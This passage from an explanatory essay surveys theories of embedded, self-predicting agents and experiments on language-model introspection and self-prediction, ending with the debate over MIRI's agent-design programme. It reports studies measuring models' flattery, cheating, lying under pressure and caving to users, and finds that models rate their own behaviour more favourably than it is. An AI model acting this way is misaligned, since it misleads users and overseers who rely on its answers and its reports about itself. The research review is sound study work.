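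Their convergence theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the true universe, including the agent, has positive weight. Under this assumption, both models converge on the true probabilities along the course of events that actually happens. The agent learns its own behaviour by the same method it uses for everything else. This is the best formal support for the view that self-modelling is ordinary prediction.

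However, Meulemans and colleagues point out that the true universe, unlike the true environment, depends on how the agent plans and on its prior weights, because different weights can lead to different actions. An agent that changes its prior to fit the true universe better may therefore change the universe it is trying to fit.

Meulemans and colleagues solve this in two ways. The first uses a reflective oracle, as in reflective AIXI. The second uses the new *reflective universal inductor*, whose oracle answers questions about the mixture's own predictions. They prove that a consistent version exists, even though the mixture includes programs that consult the oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle doesn't assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never produce an output. But all agents have to start with the same prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times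 per action, so they can't plan exactly over an unlimited future.

Joint prediction also changes how the agent treats its copies. In the earlier example, two robots can each keep $1 or give the other $10. Suppose one of them puts 60 per cent weight on universes where both run the same program, and in the rest the other robot gives half the time, whatever this one does. Giving has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = $8, and keeping has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = $3. An agent that treated the other robot's choice as fixed would keep the dollar.

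The 60 per cent needn't be an arbitrary assumption. If the robot's program is 1,000 bits long, a universe with two robots running unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000 bits to describe, plus the surroundings. A universe with two identical robots takes little more than 1,000, because the description can use the same program twice. A learner with a general preference for short programs therefore gives a considerably higher prior probability to others being like itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior links agents to their environments in this way, whichever programming language is used to measure the lengths.

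None of this settles how the agent should choose, because a theory of learning can give an agent accurate odds on its own behaviour without showing how to use them. Meulemans and colleagues decided to treat the agent's action as evidence, partly because this allows copies to cooperate, but the same reasoning misled the agent in the cosmic-ray example.

### Sink or swim

The convergence theorem covers only what actually happens, so an agent can be right about everything it observes and still be wrong about the actions it never tries. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any fixed way of behaving, there are beliefs that make it look like the best choice and that experience never contradicts. For example, an agent convinced that any change of routine leads to disaster will never change its routine, so it will never learn whether it was right.

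Joint prediction can make this worse. Suppose an agent believes that in most universes where agents like it press a button, the button is deadly. The agent never presses the button, its self-model correctly predicts that it won't, and the agent keeps its belief about the button.

*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a similar weakness. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, the agent has one mixture over environments and another over its own possible policies, and updates them separately. It looks only one step ahead, picking the best next action on the assumption that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. This can still produce long plans. The self-model first learns that the agent looks one step ahead. When the agent then looks one step beyond that predicted behaviour, it is in effect looking two steps ahead. The self-model learns this too, and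 so on.

Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI ends up planning as well as AIXI. One assumption is that the agent's class of policies includes the policy it actually follows. They gave no example of such a class, but Meulemans and colleagues supply one using reflective oracles. They say that a 2025 paper on grains of truth by Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Taylor does the same. Another assumption is, roughly, that the self-model isn't far too pessimistic about what the agent would do after an action it doesn't normally take.

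Wyeth thinks that this second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives an example of how it can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach the next island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 9 points, arriving 10 and drowning 0. If the self-model gives an 80 per cent chance that the agent will swim, jumping in has an expected value of only 8 points. The agent would in fact have swum, but it stays on shore, where it gets no evidence about what it does in water.

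Meulemans and colleagues proved that even an agent with a universal prior and a grain of truth can fail in this way. For any agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, there is a computable environment and a choice of programming language for which the agent never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs. This refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic hypothesis classes would violate their assumption. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the failure by using agents whose planning horizon grows over time.

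AIXI would jump into the water, because it assumes that it will take the best action later. But the same assumption sends the cleaning robot back into the radioactive room. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can learn to stay out of the room, but may never learn that it can swim. Wyeth suspects that designers can't fully avoid this trade-off. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* also includes a proof that an agent which trusts itself almost completely will act almost optimally, but Wyeth later marked the theorem as broken.

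In the replacement test, the agent on the island has to rely on a boatman who might not row it across. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he will, it stays on shore for the same reason. So the missing evidence is an ordinary exploration problem. But the agent can't make the boatman reliable through its own resolve, whereas an agent that could commit itself to swimming could enter the water safely.

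### A small model of a large world

A model that includes the agent can be much smaller than a model of the environment alone. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing three models of the same interaction. It measures each model's size by grouping together all histories that lead to the same predictions and counting the groups. Each group is one state, so the number of states is the number of different situations the model has to tell apart.

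Their example has a hidden bit and an agent with two actions. *Reset* sets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and *hold* leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose each reading is right 80 per cent of the time. If the agent resets and reads a 1, the odds that the bit is 1 are 4 to 1. If it then holds and reads another 1, the odds are 16 to 1, and after a third they are 64 to 1. The agent could hold for ever, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states to keep track of the odds.

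The agent in the example holds only once or twice between resets, so the odds never build up for long. A joint model of this agent in this environment needs only five states.

| Model | What it predicts | States needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment model | Observations, for any series of actions | Infinitely many |
| Agent model | Actions, for any series of observations | Finitely many |
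| Joint model | The actions and observations that actually occur together | Five |
| Restricted environment model | Observations, but only for actions this agent would take | Five, plus one that marks all other actions |

Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines the restricted environment model, which has at most one more state than the joint model. They prove the same result with the agent and environment swapped. The theorems assume a given agent and environment whose joint behaviour has definite probabilities. They describe the most compact accurate models of that behaviour, but not how an agent within the system could learn one.

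This helps the ordinary-case view answer the objection that an agent is too big to include in its own world model. Information about the agent's habits can make the rest of the world easier to describe, because the model can ignore everything that would happen only if the agent acted differently. However, an agent needs some of that omitted information to choose what to do. A model that covers only what the agent actually does can therefore be perfectly accurate about its behaviour but useless for deciding whether to change it. For example, the five-state model gives no probabilities for what a fourth reading would show if the agent held the bit three times in a row, so a planner can't use it to decide whether holding longer would be worthwhile.

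### Computers without oracles

The strongest positive results about universal agents need an oracle, which no real computer has. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a program can approximate some reflective oracle in the limit, meaning that its answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has an *anytime algorithm*, which can give an answer whenever someone stops it and tends towards the right answer as it runs longer. Like the guarantees for logical inductors, this one includes no bound on how long convergence takes. Still, nobody has shown as much for AIXI itself, and Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI excellent and perhaps underrated.

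More computing time would not turn these theories into designs for practical agents. An agent with an oracle never has to decide which calculations to spend time on, and has no use for a calculator or a notepad. Wyeth therefore no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computing power. Every agent inside a world with limited computing power is also limited, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents might be what Wyeth calls a "theory of nothing". A theorist could study what happens as computing power grows without limit, but the result might depend on whether the agent's power or its world's grows faster. The oracle assumption had removed this mismatch, which appeared earlier as the gap between twelve days and a millisecond.

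Wyeth still sees a use for the idealization, because some problems of embedded agents have little to do with computing power. For example, radiation that changes an agent's code is a problem however fast the agent computes. An agent might also read its own code and become nearly certain of its next action. A universal mixture never assigns zero probability to any other action, so the agent can consider one without dividing by zero. But nobody has worked out whether its estimates for those actions remain sensible as their probabilities shrink, which is the worry behind the five-and-ten problem.

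Other theories give up more of AIXI's framework. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is a collection of bits inside the program that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) is a formal theory of learning by an agent that is part of the physical world, and belongs to a wider programme called infra-Bayesianism. As Wyeth describes it, researchers in this programme look for learning algorithms with provable guarantees instead of trying to put probabilities on the results of unfinished calculations. Wyeth finds the programme more promising the more closely they look at it, but doubts that a collection of such algorithms would be a good model of a superintelligent system, because the system could have found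 better algorithms.

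## Whether language models predict themselves in a special way

No real computer has a reflective oracle, but language models are working predictors, and researchers can run the replacement test on them as an experiment. They can ask a model what it would do, measure what it does, and ask a different model to predict the first model's behavior.

### What each view predicts

If self-prediction is ordinary, a model should predict itself no better than it predicts another model just like it, and no better than an equally capable outsider with the same evidence predicts it. If self-prediction is special, experiments should show an advantage, or a characteristic failure, that similarity and evidence don't explain.

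A model's similarity to itself can easily be mistaken for self-knowledge. Suppose model A correctly predicts 50 of its own 100 answers, while model B correctly predicts only 40 of A's answers. A may have used information about itself, or it may have guessed what a sensible answer would be and matched its own answer because the same network produced both. A similar model trained on nearly the same text might also predict 50 of A's answers.

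Comparing a model's self-predictions with an outsider's can also mislead when the two have unequal evidence. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. An outsider who reads only the text doesn't see them. A model that uses its activations to predict itself has privileged access, but this wouldn't refute the ordinary-case view, which is about how an agent models itself, not what data it has. Similarly, someone at home can forecast their kitchen's temperature better than a neighbour can because they can read the thermometer. A fair comparison would give the neighbour the thermometer readings and the outsider the activations.

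In most of these experiments, researchers ask for the prediction in one conversation and measure the behaviour in others, so the prediction can't affect the outcome. The results therefore can't confirm or refute what theorists have proved about contrarians, Löb's theorem or the five-and-ten problem. But they help show whether real systems are worse at predicting themselves than at predicting comparable systems, which is one thing people mean when they call self-modelling special.

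People use "introspection" for at least three abilities. A model might predict its own outputs, such as the third word of its next reply. It might know its dispositions, such as how often it gives in when a user argues. Or it might detect something about its internal state, meaning the activations it is computing at that moment. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, suggests reserving the word for detecting internal states and calling the rest self-modelling or self-knowledge. Predicting outputs and dispositions bears directly on the dispute, because an outsider can try to make the same predictions. Detecting internal states is relevant only as a possible source of evidence for a self-model.

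### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on examples of the first's behaviour to predict those answers too. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, the first model was significantly better than the second at predicting the first's behaviour in new cases. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access.

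The first model may simply have simulated itself. Asked whether its reply to a prompt would begin with a vowel, it could in effect prepare the reply and check the first letter, whereas the second model would prepare a different reply. Binder and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that such simulation would count as privileged access, but not as a representation of the model's own states. It would also make little use of a self-model, because a system that learns what it will say by working it out, as Lloyd thought all deciders must, needs no abstraction of itself.

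Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald accounted for similarity between models in a 2025 study of 21 models. They compared the models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the models assigned to the relevant text. If a model's answers drew on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. Lindsey reports that the study found no such effect beyond what one would expect from a model being more similar to itself than to any other model.

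Lindsey reads the two studies as showing that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to its own learned abstractions. The results don't show that a model examines its own processing. On this reading, the model uses the same abstractions to answer a question and to predict its answer, so a second model with the same abstractions would do equally well. That is close to what the ordinary-case view predicts, and "privileged access" overstates it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that a model needs much less training data to learn to explain itself than to learn to explain another model, and the same explanation may apply there.

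The main evidence for a self-advantage without special training comes from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. They gave ten models four kinds of task and didn't let them reason in writing first:

- predict a particular word, up to the tenth, of their own reply to a prompt
- predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- identify which of five versions of a question had produced a given reply
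- write ten clues from which a fresh copy of the same model could guess a secret word

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But the study didn't control for how similar the models were. The ten models came from several companies, so each was mostly compared with less similar ones, and Song, Hu and Mahowald's explanation could still be right.

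On the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predict the choices it would make after reasoning. They also had it choose when it had to answer at once. Its predictions matched its reasoned choices much more closely than its immediate answers did, so the model wasn't just reporting its first reaction.

To find out why, the researchers examined *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the current step, in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. When they asked for a prediction, attention spread more widely over the text. Transplanting this pattern into a run that asked for an immediate answer produced about 24 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of run. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that the wider spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model predicted its choice by thinking harder about the dilemma rather than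 by examining itself. Liu and Price gave the same account of how people answer questions about their own next actions.

### Knowing one's dispositions

A disposition is a pattern across many situations, so a model can't find it by preparing a single reply. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they decide. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each option's features. Both models could report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and extra training improved the reports.

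Singh and colleagues note that such reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. Someone who had read the training examples could also say that the examples favoured risk. These models seem to have learned a rough abstraction of their own behaviour from data, as we would expect from Byrnes's account of predictive learners.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the closest thing yet to a full replacement test. They used nine evaluations of behaviour, including flattery, cheating, lying under pressure and discrimination. They tested twelve systems, made up of six small or medium-sized models and three of the strongest available (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), with each of those three tested both with and without written reasoning. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct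 exam answer in each school or university subject when a user objected, then asked the model to predict those rates.

They scored the predictions by correlation, which is 1 if the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the real ones and 0 if there is no relationship. The important comparison was with the scores for the same question about "capable AI agents in general".

| Information given | Question about the model itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Prediction from outside |
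|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured behaviour in other cases | 0.19 | not asked | 0.28 (a separate model reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself didn't. The comparison with 0.35 puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because that figure comes from averaging several other models' answers, and averages are usually more reliable than single answers. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, an advantage of only 0.02.

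A result like this would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to each model to predict. The models did behave nearly alike in one evaluation, which measured which exam subjects they found hard. But in two tests of agents that had to follow a policy, most of the variation was specific to the model. In those tests, asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour better than asking about AI in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). Other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour about as well or better, at 0.24 and 0.21. Across all the evaluations, a model's predictions from the exact questions added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models. This could reflect slight self-knowledge or just a better reading of the questions.

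The strongest models' descriptions of themselves weren't detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models, although the data can't rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about assistants, and apply it to themselves. This need not conflict with the experiments on risk, because a model could learn that it is risk-seeking without learning which situations bring this out.

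Asking models about themselves did consistently make their predictions more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 when they had the exact questions. On the test of exam ability, where a high score is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Asking about AI agents in general removed much of the bias, but not all. The bias isn't strictly about the self, because in one of the evaluations the models gave flat denials whichever model the question named. People have this kind of bias too, and one can allow for it, as with a forecaster who always underestimates rain. It matters mainly for safety, because a model's assurance that it wouldn't do something harmful is weak evidence that it wouldn't.

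### A thermometer at the bedside

Some experiments test what a system can report about its present state instead of its behaviour. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) asked a language model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection because the temperature had caused the report through its effect on the sentence.

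Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) objected in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them up and shows them the thermometer. The person can now report correctly whether they have a fever, but nobody would call that introspection. They proposed that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

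They then repeated the test with four models from OpenAI and Google, at 21 temperatures, asking for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models', and they did no better than chance at either.

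This result clearly supports the ordinary-case view, but it is unsurprising because the software that picks the words applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network never receives the setting. At most, a model could detect that it had assigned low probabilities to the chosen words.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey avoided the problem of clues in the text by changing a model's activations directly. Lindsey recorded the activations as the model read "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words. This left a list of numbers that roughly represented the concept of dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added the "dust" numbers to the activations in one layer, without changing the text.

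Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, the model could have inferred the injection from what it had already written. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. One typical failure, after an injection of "ocean", was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never reported one. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions either.

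In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect. The model seems to compare what it wrote with what it had been about to write, which a reader of the conversation can't see.

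In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of trials. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

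They also asked whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often as when asked about itself, so the injection was pushing it towards "yes" and not helping it detect anything about itself. At other layers, it reported injections more often when the question was about itself. But at one of those layers, it also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials.

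Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model had more access to the content of injections. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that an injection had happened, although its middle layers carried clear signs of one. When they first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, about a third of the maximum. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, whether the model has recognised the concept or not. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training enabled models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections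 and name 71.2 per cent of concepts that weren't in the training data.

### Smoke alarms and traces

Singh and colleagues tested whether models that detect injections into their activations can distinguish them from manipulated prompts. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

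Singh and colleagues require two things for introspection: the model must have privileged access to its own state, and it must represent that state as its own. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold would detect injections perfectly without meeting the second condition. The ordinary-case view depends mainly on whether an outsider with the same information could do as well as the model, so we can assess it without settling whether models meet that condition.

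In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (November 2026) compared OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public versions from every stage of training, with such an outsider. The researchers gave the model nine short numbered sentences, injected a disturbance into one, and asked which one they had disturbed. The outsider was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier they trained to identify the disturbed sentence from the model's activations.

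| Stage of the model's training | Probe correct | Model's own answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The trace is easy to read, and even an untrained network with random parameters carries it, since a probe was right 37 per cent of the time there. The model appears to learn during training to report a signal that was in its activations from the start. The probe did at least as well as the model, though the comparison isn't quite equal, because the probe learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none. The model's accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when the researchers injected the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

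Some apparent successes don't require the readings. In an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences with labels that the researchers had computed from its activations, and then had to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the input text matched or beat the model. When they shuffled the labels used to define the activation pattern, so that it no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. In a similar test of whether a model would trust its own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt, Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

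Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed the textual clues from this test as well. They asked four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. A hidden probe computed the score from the activations, for instance by how positive they seemed, so a model could succeed only by changing its internal state. Of 120 combinations of model, data, layer and measure, 45 showed a statistically significant effect in the right direction, but all the effects were small. On average, the probe's readings drifted upwards even when the models were given random scores. The models tested can do little to match their internal states to a target, unlike people, who on Hohwy and Michael's account learn to fit their own self-models.

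### Teaching a model to report its own workings

Models may report their internal states badly because nobody has trained them to do it. People have *proprioception*, a sense of where their limbs are, which they calibrate by looking. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, tried to give models something similar, using questions with definite answers. In many models, a router at each layer picks a few sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. Geiping asked, for example, which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". A model with 256 experts per layer would guess correctly once in 256 attempts on average.

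The models learned to answer most types of question, including ones about their second-choice words and how uncertain they had been. They didn't learn to report what share of the routing weight the top expert had received. The training left their general abilities intact, and they could answer in free conversation as well as in fixed templates.

An accurate report doesn't prove that a model is reading its internal state. If the word "cat" usually goes to the same expert, an outsider could learn that pattern from text. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) is about this kind of shortcut, in which the report bypasses the state it describes. Geiping gave less weight to training examples that one could answer from a simple table of words and experts. He also tested cases in which two experts were so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences decided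 between them, so the text couldn't be used to predict the winner. The models named one of the two but could only guess which had won. When Geiping altered the routing artificially, the models still did better than chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one. So they have some access to the routing itself, though perhaps not much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but isn't universal or reliable.

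### Training that moves the target

Training a model to predict itself can change the behaviour it is learning to predict, a difficulty that doesn't arise when it predicts something else. Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on records of its own measured behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the gains didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours, and the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

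Suppose a model abandons correct answers in 30 per cent of arguments, and developers train it to report that figure. If the training lowers the rate to 22 per cent, the reported figure is out of date. The developers can measure the rate again and retrain the model, as in the cycle that Perdomo and colleagues studied. If they had instead trained a separate model on the same record, the first model's rate would have stayed at 30 per cent, and the forecast would have been right the first time.

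Of these results, this one comes closest to the characteristic failure that the special-problem view predicts. Blandfort and Pawar call it a "fixed-point problem". Unlike a public forecast, which changes its target only when people hear it, this prediction changes the model's behaviour as the model learns it, because the same parameters produce both the behaviour and the report. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the two apart, for instance by letting a model look up a record of its past behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this could make the model's statements about itself accurate without any introspection.

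Geiping had the same problem, since the routing changed considerably during training and made old labels wrong. He kept the labels current by taking each one from the same run of the network that he was using for training. Where the routing had changed, the trained models mostly reported the new state, not the old one. This works because each routing decision happens within a single run. Measuring how often a model gives in to users takes many conversations, so developers would have to repeat the measurement after every update to keep that figure current.

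## What each view implies for research

Developers who measure a model's behaviour again after every update are treating self-modelling as routine maintenance, which may be enough if the ordinary-case view is right. On the special-problem view, researchers should develop a theory of self-reference before anyone builds a system powerful enough to redesign itself. Both inferences skip several steps, and the people who have argued longest about research priorities disagree mainly about those steps.

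### Two programmes from one view

Wentworth concludes from the ordinary-case view that research should start with a general theory of abstraction. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an AXRP podcast interview, he explains the method with the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. It keeps going while the sugar concentration rises, and when it falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists talk about the cell's goals and its model of the world, but their equations contain neither. Wentworth wants mathematics that could recover a world model from such equations, and later from the numbers inside a neural network.

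Wentworth also uses real systems to correct the theory. Some theorems seem to show that if nobody can drain money from a trader through a series of exchanges, the trader must be maximizing one fixed measure of value. Financial markets are very hard to exploit in this way, yet they have no such measure, because the prices at which they trade depend on which of their members have grown rich. Wentworth infers that the theorems tacitly assume that preferences don't depend on history.

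*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of the programme, proposes using the theory to read the concepts inside a trained AI, find one that describes what people want the AI to aim at, and redirect the AI's planning towards it.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah would leave much more to machine learning. He and Wentworth discussed how people are embedded agents too, so an AI that serves them has to identify which physical events count as their instructions. Letters typed by a cat walking across the keyboard, for example, don't count. Wentworth thought this called for a better theory of embedded agents. Shah expected trained systems to handle the problem, because they need common sense for most useful tasks and can learn it through prediction. For example, a system that processes the sentence "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce" will estimate the number of packets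 more accurately if it has learned that people exaggerate.

Shah still saw two problems: getting the AI to apply its common sense to its instructions, and making sure that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Wentworth replied that the most accurate predictor of typed instructions would simulate the whole room, including the cat, and would reveal no more about what the person wanted than the keyboard did. Shah agreed, but didn't expect training to produce such a predictor, because predicting what someone wants takes much less computation than simulating a room. Wentworth accepted this as Shah had presented it, as a forecast about trained systems rather than a design that anyone could know in advance to be safe.

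Two people can therefore expect good abstractions to solve an embedded agent's problems, and still disagree about whether engineers must understand those abstractions or only need a system that has them. The history of engineering gives some support to both views. One reader of *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, an essay by Richard Ngo (2026), pointed out that the steam engine came more than a century before thermodynamics. Another answered that James Watt's separate condenser, which made the engine far more efficient, depended on his friend Joseph Black's research into heat.

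### MIRI's case for basic understanding

MIRI's programme of *highly reliable agent design* is the main example of research that takes self-reference as a starting point. MIRI wanted a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide, including how it should model a world that contains itself, handle uncertainty about unfinished calculations, make decisions in a world that contains copies of it, and trust more powerful successors.

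In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) explains that MIRI chose most of its problems by imagining how to design a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and looking for steps its researchers couldn't carry out even then, rather than by matching each problem to a disaster they expected. Their best models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle self-reference. Soares calls this failure a symptom. He says researchers can often fix a symptom by itself, but it may also lead them to the underlying problem.

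The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked experts to review MIRI's papers. One reviewer doubted that the Löbian obstacle, which stops a program from approving a successor with the same axioms, would matter for practical systems. The reviewer thought it was probably no problem at all for reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kind of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this but thought the real disagreement was about two questions, neither of which depends on whether self-reference is special: how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could influence which kind of system came first.

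Soares rejected the common argument that the problem can be dismissed because real systems will use rules of thumb. If a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, the rule probably won't work well either.

Rob Bensinger, writing as a non-researcher, later gave a version of MIRI's case that puts little weight on the danger that agents will behave wildly once they begin to model themselves. Existing theories of reasoning, choice and self-improvement fail in many places, and the failures tend to involve an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, so one good idea might repair several of them at once. Bensinger's main worry was that a theory which breaks when the reasoner appears in it is probably wrong about reasoning in general. Someone who thinks self-modelling is ordinary prediction could accept this argument in full, because Bensinger uses self-reference to test theories,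 not to predict how machines will behave.

### Dewey's 20 per cent and 10 per cent

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed the programme from outside in *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). He agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave mature work of this kind about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered the estimate to about 10 per cent after allowing for other research.

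Dewey mainly doubted that the theory would apply to real systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system, or to design a system without the fault. Engineers would also have to approximate the theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. He put the chance that it would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25 per cent, and much of that came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017.

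Dewey also noticed that few AI researchers championed the work, although several had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to specify human values. He considered whether this was because MIRI was outside academia. Something similar had happened with MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance in philosophy but which few philosophers had adopted. But Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had studied the agent-design work closely and weren't persuaded.

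The second reduction, from 20 to 10 per cent, came mostly from a rival approach, in which developers train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. A commenter objected that this approach might look better only because fewer critics had examined it. Paul Christiano, who had developed much of it, answered that its details made it easier to criticize. He added that MIRI would face some of the same problems, since logical inductors can be unreliable in much the same ways as trained networks.

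Soares also replied to Dewey's summary of MIRI as believing that even minor mistakes in an advanced system's design would probably be catastrophic. He preferred to say that some choices look small early on but make the resulting system extremely hard to align. The designers of the programming language C made a comparable choice in the early 1970s when they marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length. A program that copies text until it finds a zero can run past the memory available for it, and this still causes security holes decades later. Soares didn't think AI software had to be free of bugs, and expected most serious flaws simply to stop a system from working.

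These were Dewey's personal estimates in 2017, and he thought it very likely that parts of his assessment were mistaken. He didn't recommend abandoning the work, because hardly anyone else would fund it, MIRI's researchers had a good record, and he thought the group was about the right size to find out whether the theory was more useful than it looked.

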